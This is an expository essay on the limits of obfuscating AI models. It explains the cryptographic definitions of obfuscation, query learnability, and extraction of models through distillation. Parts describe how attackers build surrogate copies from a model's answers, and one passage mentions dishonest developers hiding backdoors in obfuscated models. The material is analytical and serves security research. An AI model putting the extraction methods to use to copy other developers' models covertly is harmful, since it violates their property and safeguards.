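# Query access and distillation as limits on what obfuscating an AI model can hide

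## What obfuscating a model means and what queries reveal

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can read how it works. The algorithm that does the rewriting is called an obfuscator. Programmers have long scrambled code using informal methods, and cryptographers have had a mathematical theory of obfuscation since 2001. An AI model is also a program, so a developer could release an obfuscated copy that lets anyone run the model without revealing how it works.

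Even a perfect obfuscator would not hide the answers a model gives when it runs, and other people can train a new model on those answers. Obfuscation can therefore protect only what the answers do not reveal, and it is unclear how much that is for a modern AI model.

### Weights, logits and answers

A language model is a neural network made of many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix and then applies a simple fixed function to the result. The numbers in those matrices are the model's weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps until the network's outputs fit its examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights hold the result of that spending, and anyone who has them and the code to run them has the model.

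Such a model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it receives, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many recent models also write intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer.

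Commercial providers mostly offer their models through an API, an online interface that takes in a query and returns an answer while the model stays on the provider's machines. The provider decides how much to return. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a documentation page for developers, explains that the company's API does not show the raw reasoning tokens, although customers pay for them and can request a summary. In one sample usage record on that page, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer would see less than a seventh of what the model wrote.

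### Why a developer might hand out a copy

Weights are safest on the developer's own servers, but some customers want the model on their own hardware. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for putting language models on users' devices: replies come faster, and the user's data stays on the device. A local model also works where the internet connection is unreliable.

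Handing over plain weights costs the developer something. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that finding a good design for a model often costs more than the final training run, and that gathering the data is expensive too. Weights can also reveal parts of the training data, which may include private information. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, raise that worry alongside the loss of trade secrets, and describe a pipeline in which a company trains a model, obfuscates it and only then releases it. (Their own interest is in a danger of this pipeline, namely that a dishonest company could hide a backdoor in the obfuscated model.)

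The standard commercial example of obfuscation appears in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010). Alice has found a fast way to factor integers. She wants to sell Bob a program that uses her method as a subroutine to break the RSA cryptosystem, but she doesn't want to give him the method itself. If she obfuscates the program first, she can hope that Bob gets the use of it and nothing more.

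An obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original. It can be longer and slower, but Barak and colleagues limit the growth to a fixed polynomial in the original's size and running time. Its code must also be unreadable, which is the hard part to define. The best-known definition, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that the code reveal nothing beyond what the program's answers would reveal.

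The polynomial allowance is loose. An obfuscator that cubed the size of every program would satisfy it, but would turn a model with a billion weights into something no computer could store. Engineers need a much tighter limit, and the schemes that Zhou and colleagues study meet one with help from hardware. A small secure area of the chip keeps the secrets, while an ordinary graphics processor does the heavy multiplication on scrambled weights. Suppose the secure area hides a weight matrix *W* by adding a matrix *R* of random numbers. The graphics processor multiplies the input *X* by *W* + *R*, and the secure area subtracts *XR* to recover the right answer, *XW*. This hides *W* well, but computing *XR* takes as much arithmetic as computing *XW*, so the secure area saves no work by using the graphics processor. Other masks need less computation because they have more structure, which an attacker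 can try to exploit.

### Three kinds of access

An API gives users query access, also called black-box access, which means they can only submit inputs and see outputs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure that may include pre-processing, several language models and post-processing, so users may not know what produced an output. The provider can also replace the model overnight or close an account. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists other measures providers can take, such as watching for suspicious patterns of queries, limiting access and slightly altering the outputs.

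Open weights give white-box access, the ability to read, run and change the model. Anyone can download the weights, compute the full probability distribution over next tokens for any text, and read the numbers that pass between layers. Users can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. This makes it easy to adapt the model to a rare language, but Bengio and colleagues warn that it also makes the safeguards easy to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer cannot take back a release. The developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

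If the obfuscator works, an obfuscated copy on the user's machine resembles an API in what the user can read, but the developer's control over it is closer to that over open weights. The developer cannot recall the copy and, if it runs offline, cannot count the queries. The user can query it continuously for the price of the electricity, and has no account that the developer could suspend. This makes the copy better than an API for someone who wants to learn from the answers.

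The developer can choose which function to obfuscate. It could combine the weights, the safety filters and the step that picks each token into a single program that outputs only the final text. A good obfuscator would then hide the logits and the reasoning trace and prevent the user from removing the filters, neither of which the developer can do with open weights.

### What counts as a copy

Model extraction is the building of a copy of a model from its answers. The attacker sends queries, records the replies and uses them to construct a substitute, or surrogate. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three standards that a surrogate might meet. Write *f* for the original model, *g* for the copy and *x* for an input:

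- Functional equivalence requires that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input.
- Fidelity is the probability that *g*(*x*) agrees with *f*(*x*) when *x* comes from some chosen population of inputs, usually the ordinary ones. Agreement on a mistake counts.
- Task accuracy is the probability that *g*(*x*) is the correct answer, whatever *f*(*x*) was.

A spam filter illustrates the difference between task accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence. Suppose the filter sorts 100 test emails into spam and not spam, and gets 90 right. Copy A gives the same verdict as the filter on all 100, including the ten mistakes, so its fidelity is 100% and its task accuracy is 90%. Copy B also has a task accuracy of 90%, but its ten mistakes are on different emails. It disagrees with the filter on 20 emails, the ten that only the filter got wrong and the ten that only B got wrong, so its fidelity is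 80%. The test doesn't prove that A is functionally equivalent to the filter, because the two might differ on other emails.

Which copy is more useful depends on the purpose. A rival company that wants to sell a spam filter would be satisfied with B, though a copy that made no mistakes would be even better. A spammer would prefer A, because an email that gets past A will probably get past the real filter too. Jagielski and colleagues call these two motives theft and reconnaissance. The same distinctions apply to chatbots, but less clearly, because two long replies can agree in substance without sharing a sentence.

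An attacker cannot recover a model's exact weights from its answers alone. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling every weight and constant that feeds into one of these units, then halving every weight that leads out of it, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does reordering the units within a layer. Many sets of weights therefore compute the same function, and no number of queries can tell them apart. An attacker with query access can at best recover a functionally equivalent model.

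The usual way to make a copy with good fidelity or task accuracy is distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn from those as well as from the top answer. For example, if the teacher labels a photograph 90% cat, 9% dog and 1% lorry, the student can learn that this cat looks more like a dog than like a lorry. Researchers often flatten the probabilities first so that the small ones count for more. They raise each to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is called the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to one. At *T* = 2, the probabilities for the photograph become roughly 70% cat, 22% dog and 7% lorry. When a provider returns only text, the student trains on the text.

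Leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes. Distillation becomes an attack when somebody does it covertly to another company's model, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses the term "distillation attack" for such campaigns on an industrial scale. Reasoning traces are especially valuable to attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that a trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out, and so can help others reproduce what the model can do.

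### What is left for obfuscation to protect

An obfuscated program must answer queries to do its job. Whoever holds the program can collect as many answers as they have time for and use them to train a copy. Obfuscation therefore protects only what the answers do not reveal.

Designers of practical schemes accept this limit and don't try to hide more than a black box does. The security analysis in *Amulet* (2025), a scheme for protecting models on users' devices, describes what an attacker learns as "equivalent to that of a completely black-box, label-only model", which returns its top answer without probabilities. Zhou and colleagues likewise compare the surrogate that an attacker builds from scrambled weights with the one that query access alone would allow.

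How much queries reveal depends on the program. If a program multiplies its input by a secret number, anyone who enters 1 learns the secret, so obfuscating the code doesn't protect it. A program that checks a long random password replies "no" to practically every guess, so its answers reveal almost nothing and hiding the code is very useful. A large language model is not clearly like either. Its answers are long and informative, but there are too many possible questions for anyone to ask more than a tiny fraction of them.

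The remaining questions are how much a model's answers reveal, for a realistic number of queries and for each standard of copy, and whether what stays hidden is valuable. Alice's factoring method, for example, would be worth far more to Bob than the program he bought. For an AI model, what stays hidden might include the training data, the design, or the ability to fine-tune the original and remove its safeguards. But if a distilled copy does the same work for customers, hiding the rest may do little to help a developer who mainly fears a competitor.

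Evidence on these questions comes from mathematics, laboratory experiments, and reports from companies and governments. A theorem can cover every attacker with a given amount of computing time, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet. But it holds only for the functions it describes and under the assumptions it makes, and those functions can be artificial. Barak and colleagues call their main example "somewhat contrived". In an experiment, researchers can control both the original and the copy, so they can count the queries and measure how closely the copy matches the original. Most of these experiments use models much smaller than the ones companies sell, and a method that works on a small network may fail on a large one.

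Reports from deployed systems are about the frontier models themselves. In September 2026, three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory on the copying of American models by companies based in China. It names the accused companies and the models they targeted. Reports like this can establish that people are trying to copy a model, and on what scale, but they are weaker evidence of how well the copying worked, because a provider sees the queries but not the training that follows. The provider also has a commercial interest in how serious the problem looks.

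## What the formal definitions of obfuscation promise

Cryptographers define an unreadable program in three main ways. Each definition limits what a reader can learn from the code by comparison with an alternative. Virtual black-box obfuscation uses query access as the alternative, while indistinguishability obfuscation and best-possible obfuscation use other programs that compute the same function.

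The definitions treat a program as a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into a fixed number of output bits. A neural network on a digital computer fits this description because its inputs, weights and outputs are all strings of bits. In the definitions, *C* is a circuit, |*C*| is its size, *O* is the obfuscator and *O*(*C*) is the obfuscated circuit. The obfuscator may make random choices, so *O*(*C*) can differ between runs, and the definitions are therefore stated in terms of probabilities.

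### Virtual black-box obfuscation

Imagine an attacker *A* who holds the obfuscated circuit and can run it, take it apart and analyse it. *A* ends by giving a single bit, for example the answer to a yes-or-no question about the original. A second algorithm, the simulator *S*, can only send queries to *C* and knows nothing else except the circuit's size. Barak and colleagues call *O* a virtual black-box obfuscator if for every efficient *A* there is an efficient *S* such that, for every circuit *C*,

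| Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᶜ(|*C*|) = 1] | ≤ ε(|*C*|).

The raised *C* means that *S* has query access to *C*. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially. The error ε is negligible, meaning it eventually shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every other inverse power of *n* as the size *n* grows. Having the obfuscated code is therefore no more help than query access in answering any yes-or-no question about the program. If an attacker could use *O*(*C*) to tell with 99% accuracy whether a network's first weight is positive, someone with only query access could do so with about 99% accuracy.

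The definition restricts the attacker's output to one bit because it would fail without that limit. An attacker allowed to output anything could output *O*(*C*) itself, which is a working program for the function. The simulator would then have to write a working program using only the answers to its queries, and for many functions no efficient algorithm can do that. Barak and colleagues therefore chose the weakest version, which also made their impossibility proof as strong as possible. The definition protects only facts about the program, and the user still has a working copy.

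### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker definition, which makes no mention of query access. Take any two circuits *C*₁ and *C*₂ that have the same size *k* and compute the same function. An indistinguishability obfuscator guarantees that, for every efficient attacker *A*,

| Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₁)) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₂)) = 1] | ≤ ε(*k*).

This means nobody can tell which of the two circuits the developer started from. Suppose the attacker picks two equivalent circuits and the developer tosses a coin to decide which one to obfuscate. Even after seeing the obfuscated circuit, the attacker can guess which one the developer chose hardly better than by chance.

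A tiny neural network shows what this hides. The network takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and has two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two products. Here are two versions:

| Network | Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight |
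|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 1, −2 | −6 |
| B | 1 | 3, −6 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |

For the input (3, 1), the neurons of network A give 4 and 1, so its output is 4 × 4 − 6 × 1 = 10. The neurons of network B give 3 and 8, so its output is −2 × 3 + 2 × 8 = 10. The outputs agree on every other input too, because B is A with its first neuron rescaled by a factor of two, its second by a factor of three, and the two then swapped. Reordering works for any kind of neuron, but rescaling does not work for smooth alternatives to ReLU such as tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains.

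If a developer obfuscates one of these networks with an indistinguishability obfuscator, nobody can tell whether it was A or B. A layer of 1,000 neurons has an enormous number of possible orders, so a developer could give each customer a different order as a serial number and use it to trace leaked copies. Indistinguishability obfuscation would erase the serial number, because all the orders compute the same function. Barak and colleagues proved more generally that if efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, an attacker can use one to remove any watermark that leaves the program's function exactly as it was. This result doesn't cover a mark that changes the answer to one secret query, and obfuscation might even help to conceal such a mark.

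The definition does not protect anything that A and B have in common. It allows an attacker to learn that the output for (3, 1) is 10, or that the function is made of flat pieces joined along two lines. An obfuscator could satisfy the definition for this pair by turning both networks into A and revealing all of A's weights.

### Best-possible obfuscation

It is hard to see from the indistinguishability formula whether an obfuscator hides anything worth hiding. Goldwasser and Rothblum, in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007), offered a definition with a more intuitive meaning. Let *L* be a learner, an efficient algorithm that reads the obfuscated program and extracts whatever it can, with no limit to one bit. For every such *L* there must be an efficient simulator *S* such that, for any two circuits *C*₁ and *C*₂ of the same size that compute the same function,

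*L*(*O*(*C*₁)) and *S*(*C*₂) are indistinguishable.

The simulator here has much more information than the one in the virtual black-box definition, because it has the full code of *C*₂ and not just its answers. Anything people can extract from the obfuscated program, they could also extract from every other program that does the same job and is the same size as the original, so if even one of those programs hides a secret, the obfuscated program hides it too.

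Indistinguishability comes in three strengths. Computational indistinguishability means that no efficient test can tell the two outputs apart. Statistical indistinguishability means that even a test with unlimited computing time does almost no better than guessing. Perfect indistinguishability means that the two outputs have exactly the same probabilities.

Goldwasser and Rothblum simplify the definition with what they call the "empty" learner, which outputs the obfuscated program unchanged. If a simulator *S* can imitate this learner, so that *S*(*C*₂) is indistinguishable from *O*(*C*₁), then running *S* on *C*₂ and *L* on the result imitates any other learner *L*. The definition therefore requires only that an efficient *S* of this kind exists. Someone who already has an equivalent program of the right size could produce an equally good obfuscated copy themselves, and so learns nothing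 from receiving one.

### How the three definitions are related

Every efficient virtual black-box obfuscator is also a best-possible obfuscator. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove this by using the obfuscator *O* as its own simulator. If this failed, there would be two circuits *C*₁ and *C*₂ that give the same answer to every query, and an efficient test *D* that outputs 1 with noticeably different probabilities on *O*(*C*₁) and *O*(*C*₂). But *D* outputs a single bit, so the virtual black-box property supplies a simulator that uses only queries and matches *D*'s probability of outputting 1 to within ε. Because the two circuits answer every query identically, this simulator outputs 1 with the same probability *p* for both. *D*'s two probabilities are each within ε of *p*, so they differ by at most 2ε, which is too little to notice.

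Best-possible and indistinguishability obfuscation are equivalent if the obfuscator is efficient. The proof that best-possible obfuscation implies indistinguishability obfuscation uses the empty learner again. If *S*(*C*₂) looks like both *O*(*C*₁) and *O*(*C*₂), then *O*(*C*₁) and *O*(*C*₂) look like each other. Conversely, suppose that *O* is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator. The simulator can then run *O* on *C*₂, and the result looks like *O*(*C*₁), as the best-possible definition requires.

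The second argument breaks down for a slow obfuscator, because the simulator must run *O* and still be efficient. Consider an obfuscator that searches through all circuits, smallest first, and outputs the first one that computes the same function as *C*. It is a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator, since it gives the same output for any two equivalent circuits, but the search can take exponential time. Suppose that *C* checks proposed solutions to a hard puzzle that has no solution. The smallest equivalent circuit is one that always outputs 0, so anyone who reads the obfuscated version can see that the puzzle is unsolvable. Someone with only the original code might need an impossibly long search to find that out.

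If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, the search becomes fast and this obfuscator is best-possible for every circuit. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are, a general obfuscator has to work in some other way, and in 2001 nobody knew whether one could exist. Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation in 2013, but it was far too inefficient for practical use (Barak, 2016, *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*).

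### Why the guarantee depends on limited computing time

Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that the statistical version of best-possible obfuscation is very unlikely to exist for general programs. Their proof concerns 3-CNFs, which are formulas made of conditions such as "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₄ is false, or *x*₇ is true". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values meets all its conditions, and that choice is a short proof that the formula is satisfiable. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists think there isn't one.

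A perfect best-possible obfuscator for these formulas would provide such proofs. Let φ be the formula in question, and let ψ be a formula of the same size known to be unsatisfiable. Suppose we run the empty learner's simulator *S* on each, using random choices *r* for φ and *r*′ for ψ.

- If φ is unsatisfiable, then φ and ψ compute the same function, which is always 0. *S* produces the same range of outputs for both, so there must be some *r* and *r*′ for which the outputs are identical.
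- If φ is satisfiable, then the two formulas compute different functions. The outputs of *S* are working programs for those functions, so they can never be identical.

A matching pair (*r*, *r*′) would therefore be a short proof that φ is unsatisfiable, and anyone could check it by running *S* twice. The full theorem, which allows for small statistical errors, shows that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever harder classes of problems built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level. Theorists do not expect this. Because the two definitions coincide for efficient obfuscators, efficient indistinguishability obfuscation with statistical security would also imply the collapse.

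A developer who wants to obfuscate programs in general must therefore rely on attackers having limited computing time. A model behind an API does not rely on this limit in the same way, because an attacker with unlimited time still has only the model's answers. But someone who stores an obfuscated copy today can attack it again when faster computers or better algorithms arrive.

### A best-possible obfuscation that reveals its secret

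Goldwasser and Rothblum illustrate the weakness of the best-possible guarantee with ordered decision diagrams. Each diagram is a flowchart that checks the input bits one at a time, in a fixed order, and ends at 0 or 1. For a program that accepts only the password 101, the diagram checks whether the first bit is 1, then whether the second is 0, then whether the third is 1. Any wrong bit leads to 0, so the only path to 1 reveals the password.

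Every function has exactly one smallest diagram for a given order of the bits, called the canonical form, and a computer can find it quickly from any other diagram for that function. An obfuscator that publishes the canonical form is a perfect best-possible obfuscator, even against a learner with unlimited time, because it turns any two diagrams for the same function into exactly the same output. But the canonical form of a password checker reveals the password. A reader can recover a random 128-bit password by following only 128 steps of the diagram, while someone who could only guess would need about 2¹²⁷ queries on average. No virtual black-box obfuscator can produce diagrams for password checkers, because anybody could reduce its output to the canonical form and read off the password.

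The two-neuron network behaves in much the same way. Rescaling each neuron so that its first incoming weight is 1 or −1, then putting the neuron with the larger outgoing weight first, turns both network A and network B into network A. An obfuscator that has to output another two-neuron network can do no better than publish network A in full. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) identifies all the ways two networks with one hidden layer can compute the same function, and gives a program for reducing such a network to a minimal form. Apart from obvious changes such as reordering, rescaling and removing useless neurons, only one kind of change preserves the function. It relies on the identity ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*, and the weights of network A rule it out.

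The password loses its protection because the obfuscator must output a diagram. An ordinary circuit can store a hash of the password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The circuit hashes each guess and compares the result with the stored hash. Cryptographers have built password checkers of roughly this kind that provably hide the password, assuming certain problems are hard to solve.

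The best-possible guarantee covers only alternatives of the same size as the original program, and a hashing circuit may be larger than the bare password checker. The developer can get around this by first padding the checker with useless gates until it is as large as the hashing circuit. A best-possible obfuscator must then hide the password as well as the hashing circuit does. More generally, Barak and colleagues proved that, after enough padding, an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator hides the difference between two programs about as well as any other obfuscator whose output is no larger than the padded program.

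A program that is already well hidden can be harder to obfuscate. Goldwasser and Rothblum studied password checkers that mix a random number *r*, visible in the code, into every guess before hashing it. The value of *r* has no effect on the answers, so a best-possible obfuscator should remove all trace of it. But the obfuscator doesn't have the password, and its output has to keep calling the hash function with the same *r* to work. They proved that no efficient obfuscator can hide *r* in an idealised model where the hash function is perfectly random and everyone can see the calls to it. The proof doesn't rule out hiding *r* in ordinary programs, where nobody may be able to tell the hash calls from the other operations.

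### Three groups of facts about a model

The definitions make it possible to sort every fact about a model into one of three groups, according to who could find it out.

No obfuscator can hide facts that queries reveal. Barak gives the example of a program that outputs your credit card number when someone enters 0. For a language model, these facts include its answers, its refusals and any training text that a user can get it to recite. They can also include facts that no output states outright. In a membership inference attack, for example, the attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that obfuscation does not defend against such attacks.

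**Unavoidable leaks** are facts that queries do not reveal but every equally large program for the same function does. Barak and colleagues proved that such facts exist, and the same proof shows that general virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible. They built a program with two parts. The first part returns a secret string β if its input is another secret string α, and returns zeros otherwise. The second part takes a program as input and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β. Someone with only query access will practically never guess α, so they see almost only zeros. Someone with the code, however scrambled, can feed the first part to the second and get a 1. A more elaborate version, which assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, lets an attacker recover the entire original source code from any equivalent program. The construction works even for shallow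 circuits whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1, which are a simple kind of neural network.

**Avoidable leaks.** At least one equally large equivalent program hides these facts, so a best-possible obfuscator hides them too. If the credit card number appears only in a comment, deleting the comment gives an equivalent program without it. Goldwasser and Rothblum mention "embarrassing code comments" and signs of software bugs as things that obfuscation should remove. In a neural network, the order and scale of the neurons belong here, along with any serial number stored in them. Even the number of layers sometimes does. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

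ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1).

The left side is a network with two hidden layers and the right side has only one, but both return *x* when it is between 0 and 1, 0 when it is below 0, and 1 when it is above 1. Once the developer has padded the two networks to the same size, an indistinguishability obfuscator hides which one it was given.

It is harder to say where a large model's weights belong. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) studied networks with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer. They proved that every such design has a whole region of possible weights in which the function determines the weights, up to reordering and rescaling. (Other weights can differ in further ways and still give the same function, even when no neuron is superfluous.) But a function can determine a secret without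 making it practical to find. A password checker's function determines its password, for example, and a hashing circuit still hides it. The proof therefore leaves open whether someone with a working copy of such a network could compute its weights in a reasonable time, and the answer could put the weights in any of the three groups.

### Why "best possible" may amount to little

A best-possible obfuscator does not promise to hide any particular fact. If every program for a function reveals everything of value, so does the best possible obfuscation, as with the password in the decision diagram. Kalavasis and colleagues, who use indistinguishability obfuscation, write that it reduces an attacker's white-box access to roughly black-box access. The definition supports this claim only to the extent that the model has no unavoidable leaks, and nobody can check that from the definition.

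Barak explains why indistinguishability obfuscation at first seemed useless. To show that it protects a secret, you apparently have to find an equivalent program that doesn't reveal the secret. But if you had such a program, you could just use it instead of obfuscating the original.

Cryptographers got around this problem by designing programs in pairs. Suppose a program gives the same outputs whichever of two secret keys it contains. A version with only the second key cannot reveal the first. Nobody can tell the two versions apart once they are obfuscated, so the obfuscated version with the first key must hide that key too. The developer needs the second version only for the proof. With tricks like this, researchers have recovered many of the applications they once hoped to get from virtual black-box obfuscation.

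To prove that indistinguishability obfuscation hides a language model's training data, the developer would have to show that some program of the same size gives exactly the same answers and does not reveal the data. A trained neural network doesn't come with such a program. A student model distilled from the original can be trained without seeing that data, but it would almost certainly answer some queries differently. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees nothing about two programs that disagree on even one input.

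## Why functions that can be learned from queries have nothing to hide

A virtual black-box obfuscator would hide everything about a program except what its outputs reveal. For some functions the outputs reveal everything, so a perfect obfuscator is easy to build but useless. A class of functions is exactly learnable from queries if an efficient algorithm, called a query learner, can choose inputs, observe the hidden function's outputs, and produce a program that matches the function on every input. Unlike the learner in the definition of best-possible obfuscation, a query learner has no access to the program's code.

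### An obfuscator that publishes what queries reveal

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a linear function of 1,000 inputs:

*f*(*x*) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀.

The learner first sets every input to 0, and the answer is *b*. It then sets one input at a time to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. Each answer is *b* plus one weight, so subtracting *b* gives the weight. After 1,001 queries the learner has the whole function. Rounding the scores to two decimal places would not help the bank much, because the learner could enter 1,000 instead of 1 and still find each weight to within 0.00001.

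An obfuscator for linear functions can run this learner on the bank's program and publish the learner's output. The published program computes the same function and depends on the bank's code only through 1,001 answers. A simulator with query access can run the same learner and get the same program, so it can work out anything an attacker could from the published one. The security is perfect because this holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing time and may output any number of bits. Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, credits this observation to Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai.

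The published program is a list of 1,001 numbers that anybody can read. The obfuscator has removed the programmers' comments, any serial number and every other trace of how the bank wrote its code, because no query reveals those, but it hides nothing about the scoring rule. At most, any obfuscator could force someone who wants the rule to run the learner, which here takes 1,001 queries.

Whether a function is learnable can depend on its size. Wee considers programs that accept any input beginning with a secret prefix. A learner can find a 10-bit prefix in at most 1,024 queries, but cannot feasibly find a 128-bit one.

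### Why a successful simulator is a learner

Barak and colleagues explain in a footnote that the standard definition limits the attacker to one bit of output because an attacker could otherwise output the obfuscated program itself. Wee built on this point to prove that an obfuscator can protect a class of functions against attackers with many-bit outputs if and only if the class is exactly learnable from queries.

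The bank's linear function illustrates one direction. For the other, suppose that such an obfuscator *O* exists. Then an efficient simulator *S* can query the original circuit *C* and output a program that no efficient test can reliably distinguish from *O*(*C*). The proof turns *S* into a query learner.

For any input *y*, one possible test runs the program it is given on *y* and outputs the result. Given *O*(*C*), the test outputs *C*(*y*), because the obfuscated program computes the same function as *C*. The program from *S* must therefore also return *C*(*y*) most of the time, or the test would distinguish it from *O*(*C*). If the definition allows the probability of a given test output to differ by at most 1/4 between the two programs, the program from *S* returns *C*(*y*) with probability at least 3/4, up to a negligible error.

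This is true for every *y*, but each program that *S* writes may be wrong on some inputs. So the learner runs *S* many times with fresh random choices and combines the programs into one that outputs their majority answer. For inputs of *n* bits, *n*² runs are enough. If *n* is 100, the learner combines 10,000 programs, and the chance that the majority is wrong on even one of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs is below 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. The learner uses only queries, because *S* does, and the combined program almost certainly equals *C* on every input.

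The definition lets *S* start with some fixed information about programs of a given input length, and the learner gets it too. Wee points out that most proofs that a class is hard to learn also apply to learners with such information, so it rarely matters.

A customer who receives an obfuscated copy of a function that is hard to learn can then run it without the developer, and no obfuscator can meet a definition that forbids this. The theorem does not mean that obfuscation leaks the secrets of every such function.

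### How a password check escapes

Password checks, which theorists call point functions, cannot be learned from queries. Guessing almost never finds a long random password, so the answers look just like those of a program that always returns 0. By Wee's theorem, no obfuscator can protect password checks against attackers that output many bits.

The single-bit definition still allows one, because it lets the simulator depend on the attacker. If the attacker tries to find the program's output on a particular *y*, its simulator can query *y* and return the answer. A simulator for many-bit outputs has to produce a program before anyone chooses *y*, so that program must give the correct output on nearly every input.

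Wee's obfuscator for password checks uses a permutation π of the *n*-bit strings that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Let *x* be the password. The obfuscator chooses 3*n* random strings and stores each with one extra bit. The first bit records whether the number of positions where the first string and *x* both have a 1 is odd. The obfuscator computes the second bit in the same way from the second string and π(*x*), the third from the third string and π(π(*x*)), and so on. To check a guess, the program recomputes the bits with the guess in place of *x* and accepts if they all match. A 128-bit password needs 384 of these bits, and a wrong guess matches them all with probability 2⁻³⁸⁴.

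The simulator for a given attacker works like a dictionary attack. Wee proves that only polynomially many passwords make the attacker behave noticeably differently on the stored bits than on random bits. The simulator tries each password on a list of these. If one works, it runs the attacker on a genuine obfuscation of that password. Otherwise, it runs the attacker on random bits. Reading the code is therefore hardly more useful than trying a limited list of guesses.

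The proof assumes that no efficient circuit can reverse π on more than polynomially many strings. This assumption is much stronger than the usual ones in cryptography, but some assumption of this strength is necessary. Wee shows that password checks would be impossible to obfuscate if someone found a method substantially faster than exhaustive search for deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1.

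### Copies that are right almost everywhere

Exact learnability is a stricter standard than a competitor needs, since a copy that is nearly always right would be good enough. Hofheinz, Malone-Lee and Stam (2007), in *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes*, study a definition closer to this case. In it, the developer chooses the secret function at random. A tester who can query the real function then receives either the obfuscated program or the simulator's program and has to say which it is.

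The tester can compare the answers of the simulator's program with the real ones on random inputs, so the program must agree with the real function except on a small fraction of inputs that are hard to find. Hofheinz and colleagues, following earlier work by Hada and by Wee, conclude that an obfuscator can meet their definition for a class of deterministic functions only if the class is approximately learnable from queries.

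Random password checks satisfy this version. The obfuscator publishes π(*x*), and the program accepts a guess *y* if π(*y*) equals the published string. The simulator publishes π of another random password. The two programs disagree on only two inputs, and the tester can't find either without reversing π. But this construction hides the password only as a whole, since a permutation can be hard to reverse and still reveal half of its input.

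Pseudorandom functions cannot be learned from queries. Such a function uses a secret key to produce outputs that nobody without the key can tell from random ones. If the tester checks a random input, the simulator's program has to predict the function's output at a point the simulator almost certainly never queried. Predicting it would contradict pseudorandomness. The same reasoning applies to programs that decrypt messages or produce deterministic digital signatures.

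The argument applies only to deterministic functions, because a tester cannot directly compare two answers that both involve chance. A language model that returns probabilities, or always picks the most likely token, is deterministic. Whether an obfuscated copy of such a model gives its holder anything that queries could not approximate depends on how learnable neural networks are.

### Networks that are hard to learn even from chosen queries

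Some neural networks contain a pseudorandom function, which makes them as hard to learn as one. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) studied learners that can query a ReLU network on any real-valued input and receive its exact output. The learner only has to produce a function with small average squared error on normally distributed inputs. They proved that no efficient learner can do this for all networks of a certain constant depth, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions is true. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which concerns a problem related to discrete logarithms, the result holds for networks with six hidden layers.

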